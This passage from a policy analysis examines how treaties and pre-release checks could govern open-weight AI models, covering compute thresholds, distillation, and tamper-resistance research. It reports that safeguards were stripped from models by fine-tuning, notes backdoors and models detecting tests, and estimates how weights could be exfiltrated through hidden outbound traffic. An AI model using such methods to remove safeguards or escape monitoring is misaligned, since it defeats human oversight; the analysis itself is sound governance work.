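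Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, but runs between 10²² FLOP and the relevant limit do. For these larger runs, the developer must give the treaty's technical body access to the code and data and use only listed techniques, and American and Chinese inspectors must be present to approve the run.

Scher and colleagues intend the lower limit for models whose weights are already public. They accept that governments can't stop people using these models but think it's feasible to prevent "large modifications to them via post-training". For gpt-oss-120B, the limit allows further training with 2% of the original training compute. The draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers can't halve the count by switching to 8-bit numbers.

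Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s as the draft's registration limit partly because such a cluster would need two years to reach the training ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. But by the same calculation, it would reach the threshold for the ban on post-training in 73 days. The owner of a cluster just under the limit could therefore break the post-training rule without having to register.

The other gap is that people could take turns developing a published model, each fine-tuning it with just under 10²² FLOP and publishing the result for the next person to continue. Fifty-two people who each spent a week on it would add about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, five times the limit. The draft's definitions don't say whether successive runs on the same weights count together. If they do, each person would need to know the weights' training history. Casper and colleagues observe that published models are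 already modified and redistributed many times, often in several countries, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for harm.

The memory limit on unregistered clusters may restrict fine-tuning more than the limit on FLOP does. Ordinary fine-tuning of every weight often needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer stores the weight itself, the latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. A cluster with 1,280 GB could fine-tune a model with about 80 billion weights, fewer than gpt-oss-120B has. People can reduce the memory needed by leaving the original weights fixed, which lets them stay in compressed form, and training a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. The computer then no longer has to calculate corrections for the original weights, so training takes about 4N operations per token instead of 6N, where N is the number of weights in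 the original model. An adapter can't change the model as freely as full fine-tuning can, but it often works well for narrow tasks.

### What further training adds

Whether these gaps matter depends on how much a small job can improve a model. Several experiments from 2025 suggest that this depends mainly on whether a stronger model is available to learn from.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model published by the Chinese company Alibaba. They used only 1,000 questions, each with a worked solution from one of Google's closed models, so this was a form of distillation. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is a thousandth of the compute at which MIRI's draft would start to require approval.

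On the 2024 AIME, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 26.7% to 56.7%. Part of the gain came from longer inference. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning early, the researchers made it continue, which raised the score from 50% to 57%. Fine-tuning on all 59,000 questions they had collected took more than 50 times as much compute and brought little further benefit.

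DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, shows the difference between discovering an ability and copying it. DeepSeek started from its V3 model, which scored 39.2% on the same competition, and used reinforcement learning and some fine-tuning to produce R1, which scored 79.8%. It later reported that this training took about 147,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China. At 40% utilisation, that is about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, twice what MIRI's draft would allow. Sixteen chips would take more than a year to provide that many chip-hours.

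DeepSeek then had R1 and V3 produce 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned smaller published models on them. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 72.6%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in about 14 hours under MIRI's assumptions. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter model, it scored only 47% after more than 10,000 steps. The company concluded that distillation was the more economical way to improve small models, but going beyond current limits might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

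| Method and starting model | Approximate new compute | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation and longer inference, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 26.7% before, 56.7% after |
| Mostly reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-V3 | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 39.2% before, 79.8% after |
| Distillation from R1, Qwen2.5-32B | 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per pass | 72.6% after |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-32B | More than 10,000 steps | 47% after |

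The test has only thirty problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by more than three percentage points. Mathematics also suits these methods unusually well, because a computer can check the final answer.

Reinforcement learning may also add less than such scores suggest. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given hundreds. The training had mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already find occasionally. Distillation, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

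Greater reliability may be what someone needs to make a model do something dangerous. An agent that has to complete fifty steps correctly will usually fail if it gets each one right 90% of the time. But the result suggests that reinforcement learning with little compute can't easily supply knowledge the model lacks. Casper and colleagues cite research indicating that models learn most of their core knowledge during pre-training. A short fine-tuning run might therefore make a model much better at using what it knows about programming without making it an expert in virology.

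The extra three weeks of training that improved Mistral Large 4's programming score probably needed far more compute than a small cluster could provide. If Mistral used all 4,000 of its chips throughout, the training took about 2 million chip-hours, which would take 16 chips 14 years. This is an upper estimate, because Mistral may have used only some of its chips.

Longer inference doesn't count as training, so none of the three counting rules covers it. MIRI's definition of training methods excludes any method that doesn't change the model's parameters. Longer inference can make results worse, as it did for the largest Gemma 4 model in the laptop test. When it does help, each answer takes more time and computing, so an unregistered cluster can run fewer agents at once. Scher and colleagues see better use of inference or fine-tuning as a major risk to their treaty, because one discovery could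 make existing models much more capable with little warning.

Distillation is the hardest of these methods to cover with a compute rule. The student learns some of the teacher's abilities from text, without receiving its weights. Under the EU guidelines, the compute that trained the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total. The compute that generated the examples counts if they are private, but not if they are publicly accessible. A verifier who wanted to count the teacher's training would need to know where the student's training text came from. A thousand worked solutions fit in a file smaller than many photographs, and the file may not record which model wrote them.

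Someone with a small cluster can bring a published model somewhat closer to the level of its teacher, the best model they can query, but the experiments above give little reason to expect it to surpass the teacher. Closed developers can make copying harder by hiding their models' reasoning or refusing suspicious customers, but nobody can refuse access to a teacher that is itself a published model.

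### Falling training costs

Even someone who starts from random weights needs less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, because developers find better algorithms and better training data. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the time until today's requirement falls to some target is:

years = log(compute needed today / target compute) / log(g)

Estimates of g range from 3 to 60, which makes a great difference to how long a training threshold remains useful.

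| Yearly gain | From 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP | From 10²⁵ to 10²² FLOP | From 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 9.8 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 3.9 years | 6.0 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 2.5 years | 3.9 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |

The 3-fold figure that Scher and colleagues use is a historical average from research on how accurately language models predict text, and progress can be much faster for a time. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

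To give the same protection, the limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall as fast as the compute needed for training. If training became 3 times as efficient each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. With a 16-fold yearly gain, it would have to fall to a single H100 after one year. This is why MIRI's draft also restricts research into more efficient training.

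The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Estimates based on text prediction leave out most of what developers gain from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so they may be too low for the abilities that worry governments. The higher figures tend to come from benchmark scores, and from measuring how soon a model that uses less compute matches an earlier leader. These measures may be closer to what a verifier needs to know. However, developers who know a benchmark can train for it, and the model that reaches a score with the least compute may be weaker at everything else.

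Distillation also inflates the higher figures. If a student trained with 10²¹ FLOP matches a teacher trained with 10²⁴, comparing only those two numbers gives a thousandfold gain in efficiency, although the student could not have done it without the teacher. The thousandfold figure is still relevant to a verifier concerned with copies of existing abilities, because an evader can use the teacher too. It is a much weaker guide to how much compute someone would need to develop an ability that no available model has. After a halt to large training runs there would be no new teachers, so progress of this kind should slow down.

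The figures in the last two columns also depend on the assumption that gains continue over several orders of magnitude. Some improvements work well only in large runs, so a method that reduces a requirement from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP may not reduce it to 10²². For planning a treaty, the range of 3-fold to 6-fold seems a safer basis for new abilities, while the higher figures seem more useful as a warning about how quickly others can copy old ones.

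Defenders of training thresholds reply that the leading models also keep improving and still need very large training runs. On this view, a threshold only has to identify the models ahead of the rest, not every model with a given ability. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10–20 most advanced models. They consider thresholds increasingly difficult to use for tracking a fixed level of ability, since algorithms improve and the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. The AI Act similarly defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models at the time.

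A threshold meant to identify the leading developers has to rise as they use more compute. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP dates from 2023, and Grok 4 used about 50 times as much. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed this threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. A threshold meant to prevent a particular danger has to fall, because creating the same danger takes less compute each year, so one threshold can't serve both purposes.

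Which of the two a government needs depends on the danger. Against cyberattacks, defenders with the newest models may be able to fix weaknesses before older models become cheap enough for every criminal to train. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would always work, because defences can arrive too late and some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may remain much easier to carry out than to stop. A model that can help someone make a dangerous virus is still dangerous when better models exist.

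The reply is also weak for a treaty that halts development, because the leading models would stop improving while every discovery made despite the research restrictions would bring what small clusters can produce closer to them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, counted algorithmic progress among the main difficulties of verification and expected that agreements might eventually have to cover post-training and inference as well. For models whose weights are already public, a lower threshold would not stop anyone who downloads them from benefiting from the compute already used to train them.

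## Checks before weights are published

To limit what people can do with a model, a government has to act while one identifiable party still holds the weights. At that stage it can ask the developer for records, test the model and, if the law allows, forbid the release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can publish a closed model at any time but can never undo the publication. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes models of its own.

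### From the finished file to the download

A check before publication could have five steps.

| Step | What happens | State of the research |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the weights | The developer calculates a hash of the finished file and gives it to the verifier | Ready |
| 2. Link them to a training run | The developer shows that the run it declared produced this file | Partly designed, but a developer might forge the evidence |
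| 3. Test the model | A tester measures dangerous abilities, before and after fine-tuning the model | Possible now, but without an agreed method |
| 4. Decide | The authority permits, restricts, delays or forbids publication | No agreed thresholds |
| 5. Match the published file | Anyone can hash the download and compare it with the registered hash | Ready |

The sequence combines parts of several proposals. Baker and colleagues include the second and third steps in their plan for verifying agreements, because a verifier who knows which model, data and code a developer used can run any tests the rules require. The first and last steps use hashes much as Shavit's scheme does, but they hash the file that the public downloads.

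A government can skip the second step, checking how the developer made the file, if its rules only concern what the file can do. It needs the training history if it caps training compute, or if the developer claims to have kept dangerous material out of the training data. Shavit's training transcripts could settle both questions if nobody could fake them. Casper and colleagues also discuss cryptographic proofs that a developer excluded certain data, but think these would take far too much computation for runs with billions of parameters and trillions of pieces of data.

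A developer might also present a modified copy of another company's published model as a new model of its own. Statistical tests can show with little computation whether two given models have a common origin. According to Casper and colleagues, these tests don't yet work well for models merged from several others or distilled from another model.

For the third step, the tester could work in a trusted cluster, as in Shavit's scheme, but the cluster would have to be fairly large. Fine-tuning all of Mistral Large 4 takes nearly 17,000 GB of memory at about 16 bytes per weight, which is the combined memory of 210 H100s. A tester who trained only an adapter would need far fewer chips.

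Checking that the published weights are the ones that were tested is the last and easiest step. A computer that hashes a gigabyte a second can process the 1,600 GB of DeepSeek's larger V4 model in less than half an hour. If the result matches the registered hash, the download is the file that the tester examined. Even a rival government that took no part in the tests can confirm this.

Comparing hashes would also show whether a developer had kept training the model after the test. The published version of Mistral Large 4, for example, had three more weeks of training than the preview, so a test of the preview would not have covered it. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training, design, tools or form of release.

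Compressed versions of a model are harder to check because their hashes don't match the original's. For example, Unsloth's ten versions of Mistral Large 4 each have a different hash. If the developer publishes a compressed version itself, the verifier can repeat the compression on the tested file and compare the results. This check can't cover versions that other people make later.

If the verifier discovers a day after publication that the published file doesn't match the tested one, it is too late. To avoid this, the verifier could keep the tested file and upload it itself, or a repository such as Hugging Face could hold back any large model whose hash isn't on the verifier's list. Neither measure would stop a developer from leaking a different file anonymously.

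### What the tests have to show

Users of a published model can switch off any filter that runs alongside it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of published text models to disable their safeguards. Most users don't need the skill to do this themselves. Tse and colleagues warn that one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and share the result for anyone to download.

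A tester should therefore assume that the safeguards will be gone, and measure what the model can do for the most capable people likely to use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also says that a worst-case assessment of a published model has to include malicious fine-tuning. Developers rarely report such tests. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of widely downloaded 2025 models from ten organisations. Only OpenAI, for its gpt-oss models, described malicious fine-tuning before publication, though others may have done it without reporting it.

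The tester has to measure a model's ability as well as its willingness to help. For *TamperBench*, a set of tests for published models, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) modified Qwen3-8B to comply with as many harmful requests as possible. In one case, the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may answer every question but be too damaged to help anyone do harm.

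The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone fine-tune a model with up to 10²² FLOP without approval, so a tester should use at least that much. This would be a small expense for a company that has just trained a leading model. The tester should also give the model relevant documents and search tools, since its users will do the same.

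A test that finds dangerous behaviour is stronger evidence than one that finds none. If a tester can get dangerous help from the model, other people can too, whereas a tester's failure doesn't rule out success by someone with more money or newer methods. Tse and colleagues say that tests that involve tampering with the model give a tighter upper bound on its worst behaviour than ordinary questioning does. But these tests show only the worst behaviour that one team managed to produce, so the model could be capable of worse. The most advanced models also increasingly detect when they are being tested.

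Somebody then has to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, where the risk is acceptable even for versions without safeguards, the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or only to approved users, and in the red zone it suspends the release. Tse and colleagues would treat a published model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, but they leave the exact level to an overall judgement that includes how well society could cope with an attack.

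Part of that judgement involves comparing the model with what people can already get. If another published model gives criminals the same help, blocking a new one achieves little. However, if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, they could all pass this test while the total risk rises a great deal. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the trend across releases as well.

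### Safeguards that users can remove

Safeguards have so far not survived fine-tuning, which makes the decision to publish weights harder. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 published models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with extra defences. They tried nine kinds of tampering with up to 40 settings each, and counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on general knowledge and reasoning. They rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with high scores for specific and convincing answers.

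The testers removed the safeguards from all 21 models. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, and the undefended models with 7–8 billion parameters reached 0.86–0.90. In early tests with fewer attacks, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.88 and 0.93.

The defences either failed or damaged the model. One lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the original. Another reduced one model's score for harmful answers from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 training steps, but every model still scored 0.82 or above against the full-strength attack.

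Weak attacks like this one help explain why developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of training steps. Casper and colleagues know of no defence that has lasted more than several hundred steps when tested by outsiders.

Many companies let customers fine-tune closed models on company servers, and researchers removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting publication therefore misses the real weakness. This is a fair objection to treating closed models as safe. But a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, and can withdraw the modified model if it misses something, while the developer of a published model can do neither.

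### Keeping dangerous material out of training

A more promising approach is to prevent the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological weapons. A program flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of those documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents.

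The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject but just as well on unrelated ones. The researchers then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The models still resisted relearning the subject, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with defences added after training.

This attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. It used about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the training formula, or 0.06% of the compute used to train the original model. Scher and colleagues' draft would let anyone use nearly 800 times as much without approval. That would be enough to train a model of this size on about 240 billion tokens, probably far more than anyone has written on the subject. A lack of suitable text may therefore hinder attackers more than a lack of chips, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how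 much the lack of text would hinder them.

Filtering also doesn't stop users from giving the model the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. A second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, prevented this. However, no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can search for the right document may not need the model, but a capable model could save that person the work of reading and combining many documents.

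Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a substitute subject. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the filtered model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute.

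The factor of 7,000 describes how little the model knew about medicine before anyone tried to restore that knowledge. Restoring it was much easier than that figure might suggest, though it took 13 times as much text as it did for a model that had learned medicine and then been trained to forget it.

| Safeguard | Largest models | Attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, with or without extra defences | 8 billion parameters, with early tests at 32 and 70 billion | Nine kinds of tampering, up to 40 settings each | Testers removed the safeguards from all 21 models |
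| Removing documents from the training data | 6.9 billion parameters | 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens | The models resisted, except when testers also supplied documents |
| Removing tokens from the training data | 1.8 billion parameters | Fine-tuning until medical knowledge returned | This took 13 times as much text as undoing a method of forgetting |

It is uncertain whether filtering would work as well in the largest published models. DeepSeek's V4 has more than 200 times as many parameters as O'Brien and colleagues' models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering left larger models further behind unfiltered ones, but that larger models also needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their original training. *DETER* (2026) tries to improve on filtering by using the excluded text to make a model harder to retrain. It notes that earlier methods can be much less durable than reported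 when fine-tuning settings are stronger.

How well filtering works also depends on the subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can work for whole fields of science but seems ineffective for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as rudeness. They cite a study in which one form of filtering did not work for gpt-oss. Cybersecurity may be especially difficult because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

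Models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text are another uncertain case. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies how much compute it takes to undo filtering in such models, because nobody had tested this. Earlier researchers had shown that Evo 2 gained some potentially dangerous abilities when they fine-tuned it on the viral genomes that its developers had left out of its training data.

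Filtering the training data looks like the best available safeguard for a published model, but a verifier should treat it only as a way to make misuse harder, because someone may still be able to restore the dangerous ability. Filtering also has to happen before training, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model may have to train a new one from the beginning.

### Inspection by any government

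Publishing a model's weights makes one kind of verification easier, because any government can test them without trusting the developer. According to The Wire China, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested DeepSeek's models for unsafe behaviour, and a think tank affiliated with the Chinese government has evaluated 15 leading published coding models.

Published models have an advantage over closed ones because foreign testers can download the same file as the public. The developer can't give them a harmless version and everyone else a dangerous one. Two governments can also run the same test on files with the same hash and, if their results differ, look for the reason.

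However, researchers can find only the abilities and behaviours that their methods can bring out. A standard test of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at publication would have missed the mathematical ability that Muennighoff and colleagues later brought out with a little fine-tuning and longer inference. A model may also have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered only by a particular input, which researchers could easily miss if they never tried that input.

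Timing is a greater problem, because by the time foreign researchers can download a model, so can everyone else. If the researchers find that it can carry out serious cyberattacks, governments can tell companies to fix their software, ask hosts to stop offering the model, and judge the next release more strictly. But they can't take back the copies people have already downloaded.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could let foreign inspectors test them a few weeks before release. Secrecy would matter only until the release date, whereas the developer of a closed model has to protect its weights from inspectors indefinitely. The inspectors should still work in a trusted cluster, since a government that obtained an early copy of a model with strong hacking skills could use it before anyone else had prepared.

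### Staged release, delay and restricted access

A developer whose tests leave some doubt can release the model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, and then Z.AI offered wider access through its own servers. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is the company's own account. In 2025, none of the ten developers that Casper and colleagues reviewed, including Z.AI, reported a staged release.

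Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers and can still respond to misuse or cancel the release. Casper and colleagues expect a developer preparing to publish to leave this fine-tuning largely unrestricted, so that it can observe realistic misuse while it has time to react. However, a criminal who knows the weights will be public next month has good reason to wait for them.

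Developers may be able to let people run a model without giving them all of it. A developer could keep some layers of the model on its own server, but this slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts. It could also encrypt the weights so that the model works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Casper and colleagues say that such systems can currently handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. V4 has more than ten thousand times as many.

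Another option is to give selected researchers access and never publish the model. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights themselves, not just the ability to ask the model questions. If the developer lets researchers download the weights, any of them could leak a copy. If they have to work on the developer's machines, the developer chooses who may study its product. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers of published models don't consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and put legal or technical obstacles in their way. Independent researchers can at least start work on a published model without asking permission.

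Delaying publication could give companies time to use the closed version to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a copy that nobody could monitor. A delay of a few months would help much less against a biological weapon if the necessary vaccines or laboratory controls took years to prepare.

If published models trail closed ones by about four months, delaying publication by three months would nearly double the gap. Small companies that build products on published models would have to use older ones or pay a closed provider. Hospitals that can't send patients' data to an outside server would have to use older models. Tse and colleagues value published models because defenders can run them on their own machines to investigate attacks, and these defenders would have to wait too.

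A developer that delays alone may accept these drawbacks for little benefit, because a competitor can publish a similar model in the meantime. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish a model after minimal evaluation even if another would consider it too dangerous to release. They propose that developers make a model more open only as they demonstrate its safety. Companies would have to agree on what counts as demonstrating safety for this to work across all of them, and Tse and colleagues say that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to published models.

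## How proposed agreements and current policy treat published models

Only governments could make every developer follow the same threshold before publishing. Two groups of researchers have proposed detailed agreements between the United States and China. Neither proposal has a complete rule on publication, and existing policy requires much less than either.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would govern the treaty through a council in which each has a veto. A technical body under the council would run inspections and could tighten the treaty's limits immediately in an emergency. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades, until researchers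 know how to build such systems safely.

The technical body could make exceptions to the draft's limits on new training (10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²² without approval) for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The upper limit is about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3, which was close to the best models of August 2025. V4's pre-training took almost ten times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because better algorithms will make a model trained at the limit more capable by the time any treaty takes effect.

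Under the draft, companies could keep running the models they already have, but only in monitored data centres. The draft restricts further training of published models but not their use.

The draft treaty's articles on training, chips and research contain no specific rule against publishing weights. A developer whose training run needs approval must give the technical body copies of the model on request, and the body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. The body can also test the finished model to check whether the treaty's thresholds are still low enough, but the draft doesn't make publication depend on the result.

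This leaves a gap for closed models trained before the treaty takes effect. If xAI published Grok 4 the day after, everyone would have a model trained with about 500 times as much compute as the treaty allows for a new one. Negotiators could close the gap quite easily by forbidding anyone to publish a model trained with more compute than the limit. They would only have to enforce this against the few companies that hold such models.

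Scher and colleagues may have paid little attention to publication because they want the halt to begin before anyone has trained a dangerous model. The use of such a model would be much harder to control than its creation. Nobody can reliably predict when one will be trained, so they want governments to stop well before they expect it to happen. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to research towards superintelligence. This reason for paying little attention to publication weakens each time a developer publishes a more capable model before a treaty is signed.

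### Restricting research

The draft also restricts four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, distributed training that could escape monitoring, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. The technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. States would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it didn't make AI more capable in general.

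These rules might restrict published models indirectly. DeepSeek's paper on V4 describes how the company designed and trained the model, and the treaty could forbid such a paper even if it allowed publishing the weights. But anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can see much of the design. The technical body would have to decide whether publishing a model with a new design counts as publishing restricted research.

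Scher and colleagues find precedents in American law for restricting research. Since 1946, the United States has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. The government also used arms export rules to hold back private work on cryptography until 1996. These examples show that states can restrict research, but AI research is already spread across many companies and universities, and much of it is public.

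To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while some 70,000 people attend the top conferences. Watching the company staff seems feasible, but the conference group is much larger, and a new training method could come from a few people with ordinary computers.

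Under the draft, a state that suspected another of cheating could request an inspection, and the suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council must agree unanimously, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. The draft also allows at most 20 inspections a year in any one country, which might be enough for suspicious data centres but would be useless for finding copies of a published model. If a state tried to build superintelligence, others could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb it, but none of these measures would recover weights that people had already downloaded.

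### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as a scenario that runs to 2040. In it, the United States and China stop training new models, then resume under joint rules once each can see what the other's chips are doing. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, report that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. They put the cost of the first monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion and expect it to add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

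When training resumes, existing companies train models in monitored data centres, under a shared capability limit that the two governments raise together. According to Astral Codex Ten, the governments stop raising it in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and spend roughly a decade using systems at that level to work out how to make stronger ones safe. In the scenario itself, the systems take over some functions of government around 2040.

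Plan A rejects a much longer halt because it predicts that the deal will eventually break down. Nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A long halt would also give hidden projects more time.

Under the plan's central mechanism, total research transparency, companies must publish their algorithms and let people use their models, but not publish the weights. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* says the main attraction is the chance to find out what is frightening and stop doing it. Companies would also have less reason to race for new algorithms if competitors could use them immediately.

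Plan A advises against publishing the weights of the most advanced models. *Executive summary*, a blogger's unofficial digest of the plan, quotes two main reasons. The first is that a hidden project could use published weights to start an intelligence explosion, which would probably go very quickly once the project had a capable enough model. In the plan's default forecast, superintelligence arrives only two months after AI surpasses top human experts. The second is that users can easily remove a published model's safeguards. Terrorists might then use the model to design biological weapons, and defending against these is much harder than attacking with them.

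Publication would also defeat the plan's method of controlling models that may be unsafe. Astral Codex Ten describes guarded data centres where staff are searched for USB drives and network connections are so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. Connections that slow would be difficult to maintain at a site that serves many customers. A thousand racks that each send 20 KB/s of text send 20 MB/s in total. If an evader could hide a terabyte of weights in 0.1% of that traffic, copying them out would take about a year and a half. Limiting the evader to 0.01% would extend this to 16 years. The operators would therefore have to inspect outgoing traffic very thoroughly as well as limit its volume.

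The advice covers only frontier models, so it doesn't establish when an older model becomes safe to publish. The shared ceiling couldn't be used to decide this, because it is meant for models that stay in guarded data centres. Governments would need a second, lower ceiling for publication. They could raise it as defences improved, but lowering it would have no effect on models that people had already downloaded.

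Plan A also has to finish before a university department can train a dangerous model. Astral Codex Ten gives no exact date but calls for the plan to achieve its aims before "a few decades are up". Suppose a dangerous model needs 100 times as much training compute as Grok 4, and a university has 64 H100s, which can do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days. If the compute needed falls 3-fold each year, the university would be able to train the model after about 11 years, or after about 7 years if it falls 6-fold. To keep the model out of the university's reach for 30 years, governments would have to slow the decline to about 1.5-fold a year, even if chips didn't improve. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress and have most improvement come from more chips, but slowing it to that rate would be a very large reduction.

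| | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary | Slow progress enough for safety research to keep up |
| New training | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP, with possible exceptions | Allowed in monitored data centres, under a shared ceiling on capability |
| Research | Bans or supervises work that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train | Makes nearly all research public and bans the most dangerous directions |
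| Publishing new weights | No specific rule | Advises against it for frontier models |
| Response to a serious violation | Sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force | Destruction of the violator's data centres, followed by retaliation |

### Does open research help hidden projects?

Critics of Plan A object that publishing every algorithm would greatly help anyone with hidden chips. A hidden project would need fewer talented researchers, and it would have the methods even if the weights stayed secret. By the earlier estimates, 30,000 hidden H100-equivalents would take about 16 months to match Grok 4's training compute. If a legitimate laboratory published an algorithm that made training ten times as efficient, the hidden project could do the equivalent training in about seven weeks.

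The ban on dangerous techniques might even help a violator choose what to try. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organisation Forethought, points out that companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them before the two governments decided which were too dangerous to use. Someone who broke the deal could then adopt all the forbidden techniques almost at once.

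The AI Futures Project accepts that published algorithms would reach hidden projects and that nobody could take them back. It would encourage companies to make improvements that are hard to copy or of little use to a small project. Examples are huge collections of training tasks, software designed for particular chips, and methods that work only at a very large scale. This would reduce the problem, but a new model design or training algorithm can fit in a short paper, and a hidden project could use it the next day.

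Keeping an extremely efficient algorithm secret has a different weakness. If only the American and Chinese governments knew of it, each could use it on hidden chips, and neither could be sure that the other hadn't. The same problem could arise under MIRI's draft, because inspectors from both countries would see the code for larger training runs. A ban on research into such algorithms would avoid the problem only if people obeyed it.

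Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, has criticised Plan A for letting a small elite decide which research to permit. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that the plan would not create a worldwide central planner. American and Chinese regulators would agree to ban egregiously dangerous lines of research. Total research transparency would cover the evidence behind a ban, so outsiders could challenge a bad decision, although they couldn't overrule it.

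### Could Plan A remain stable?

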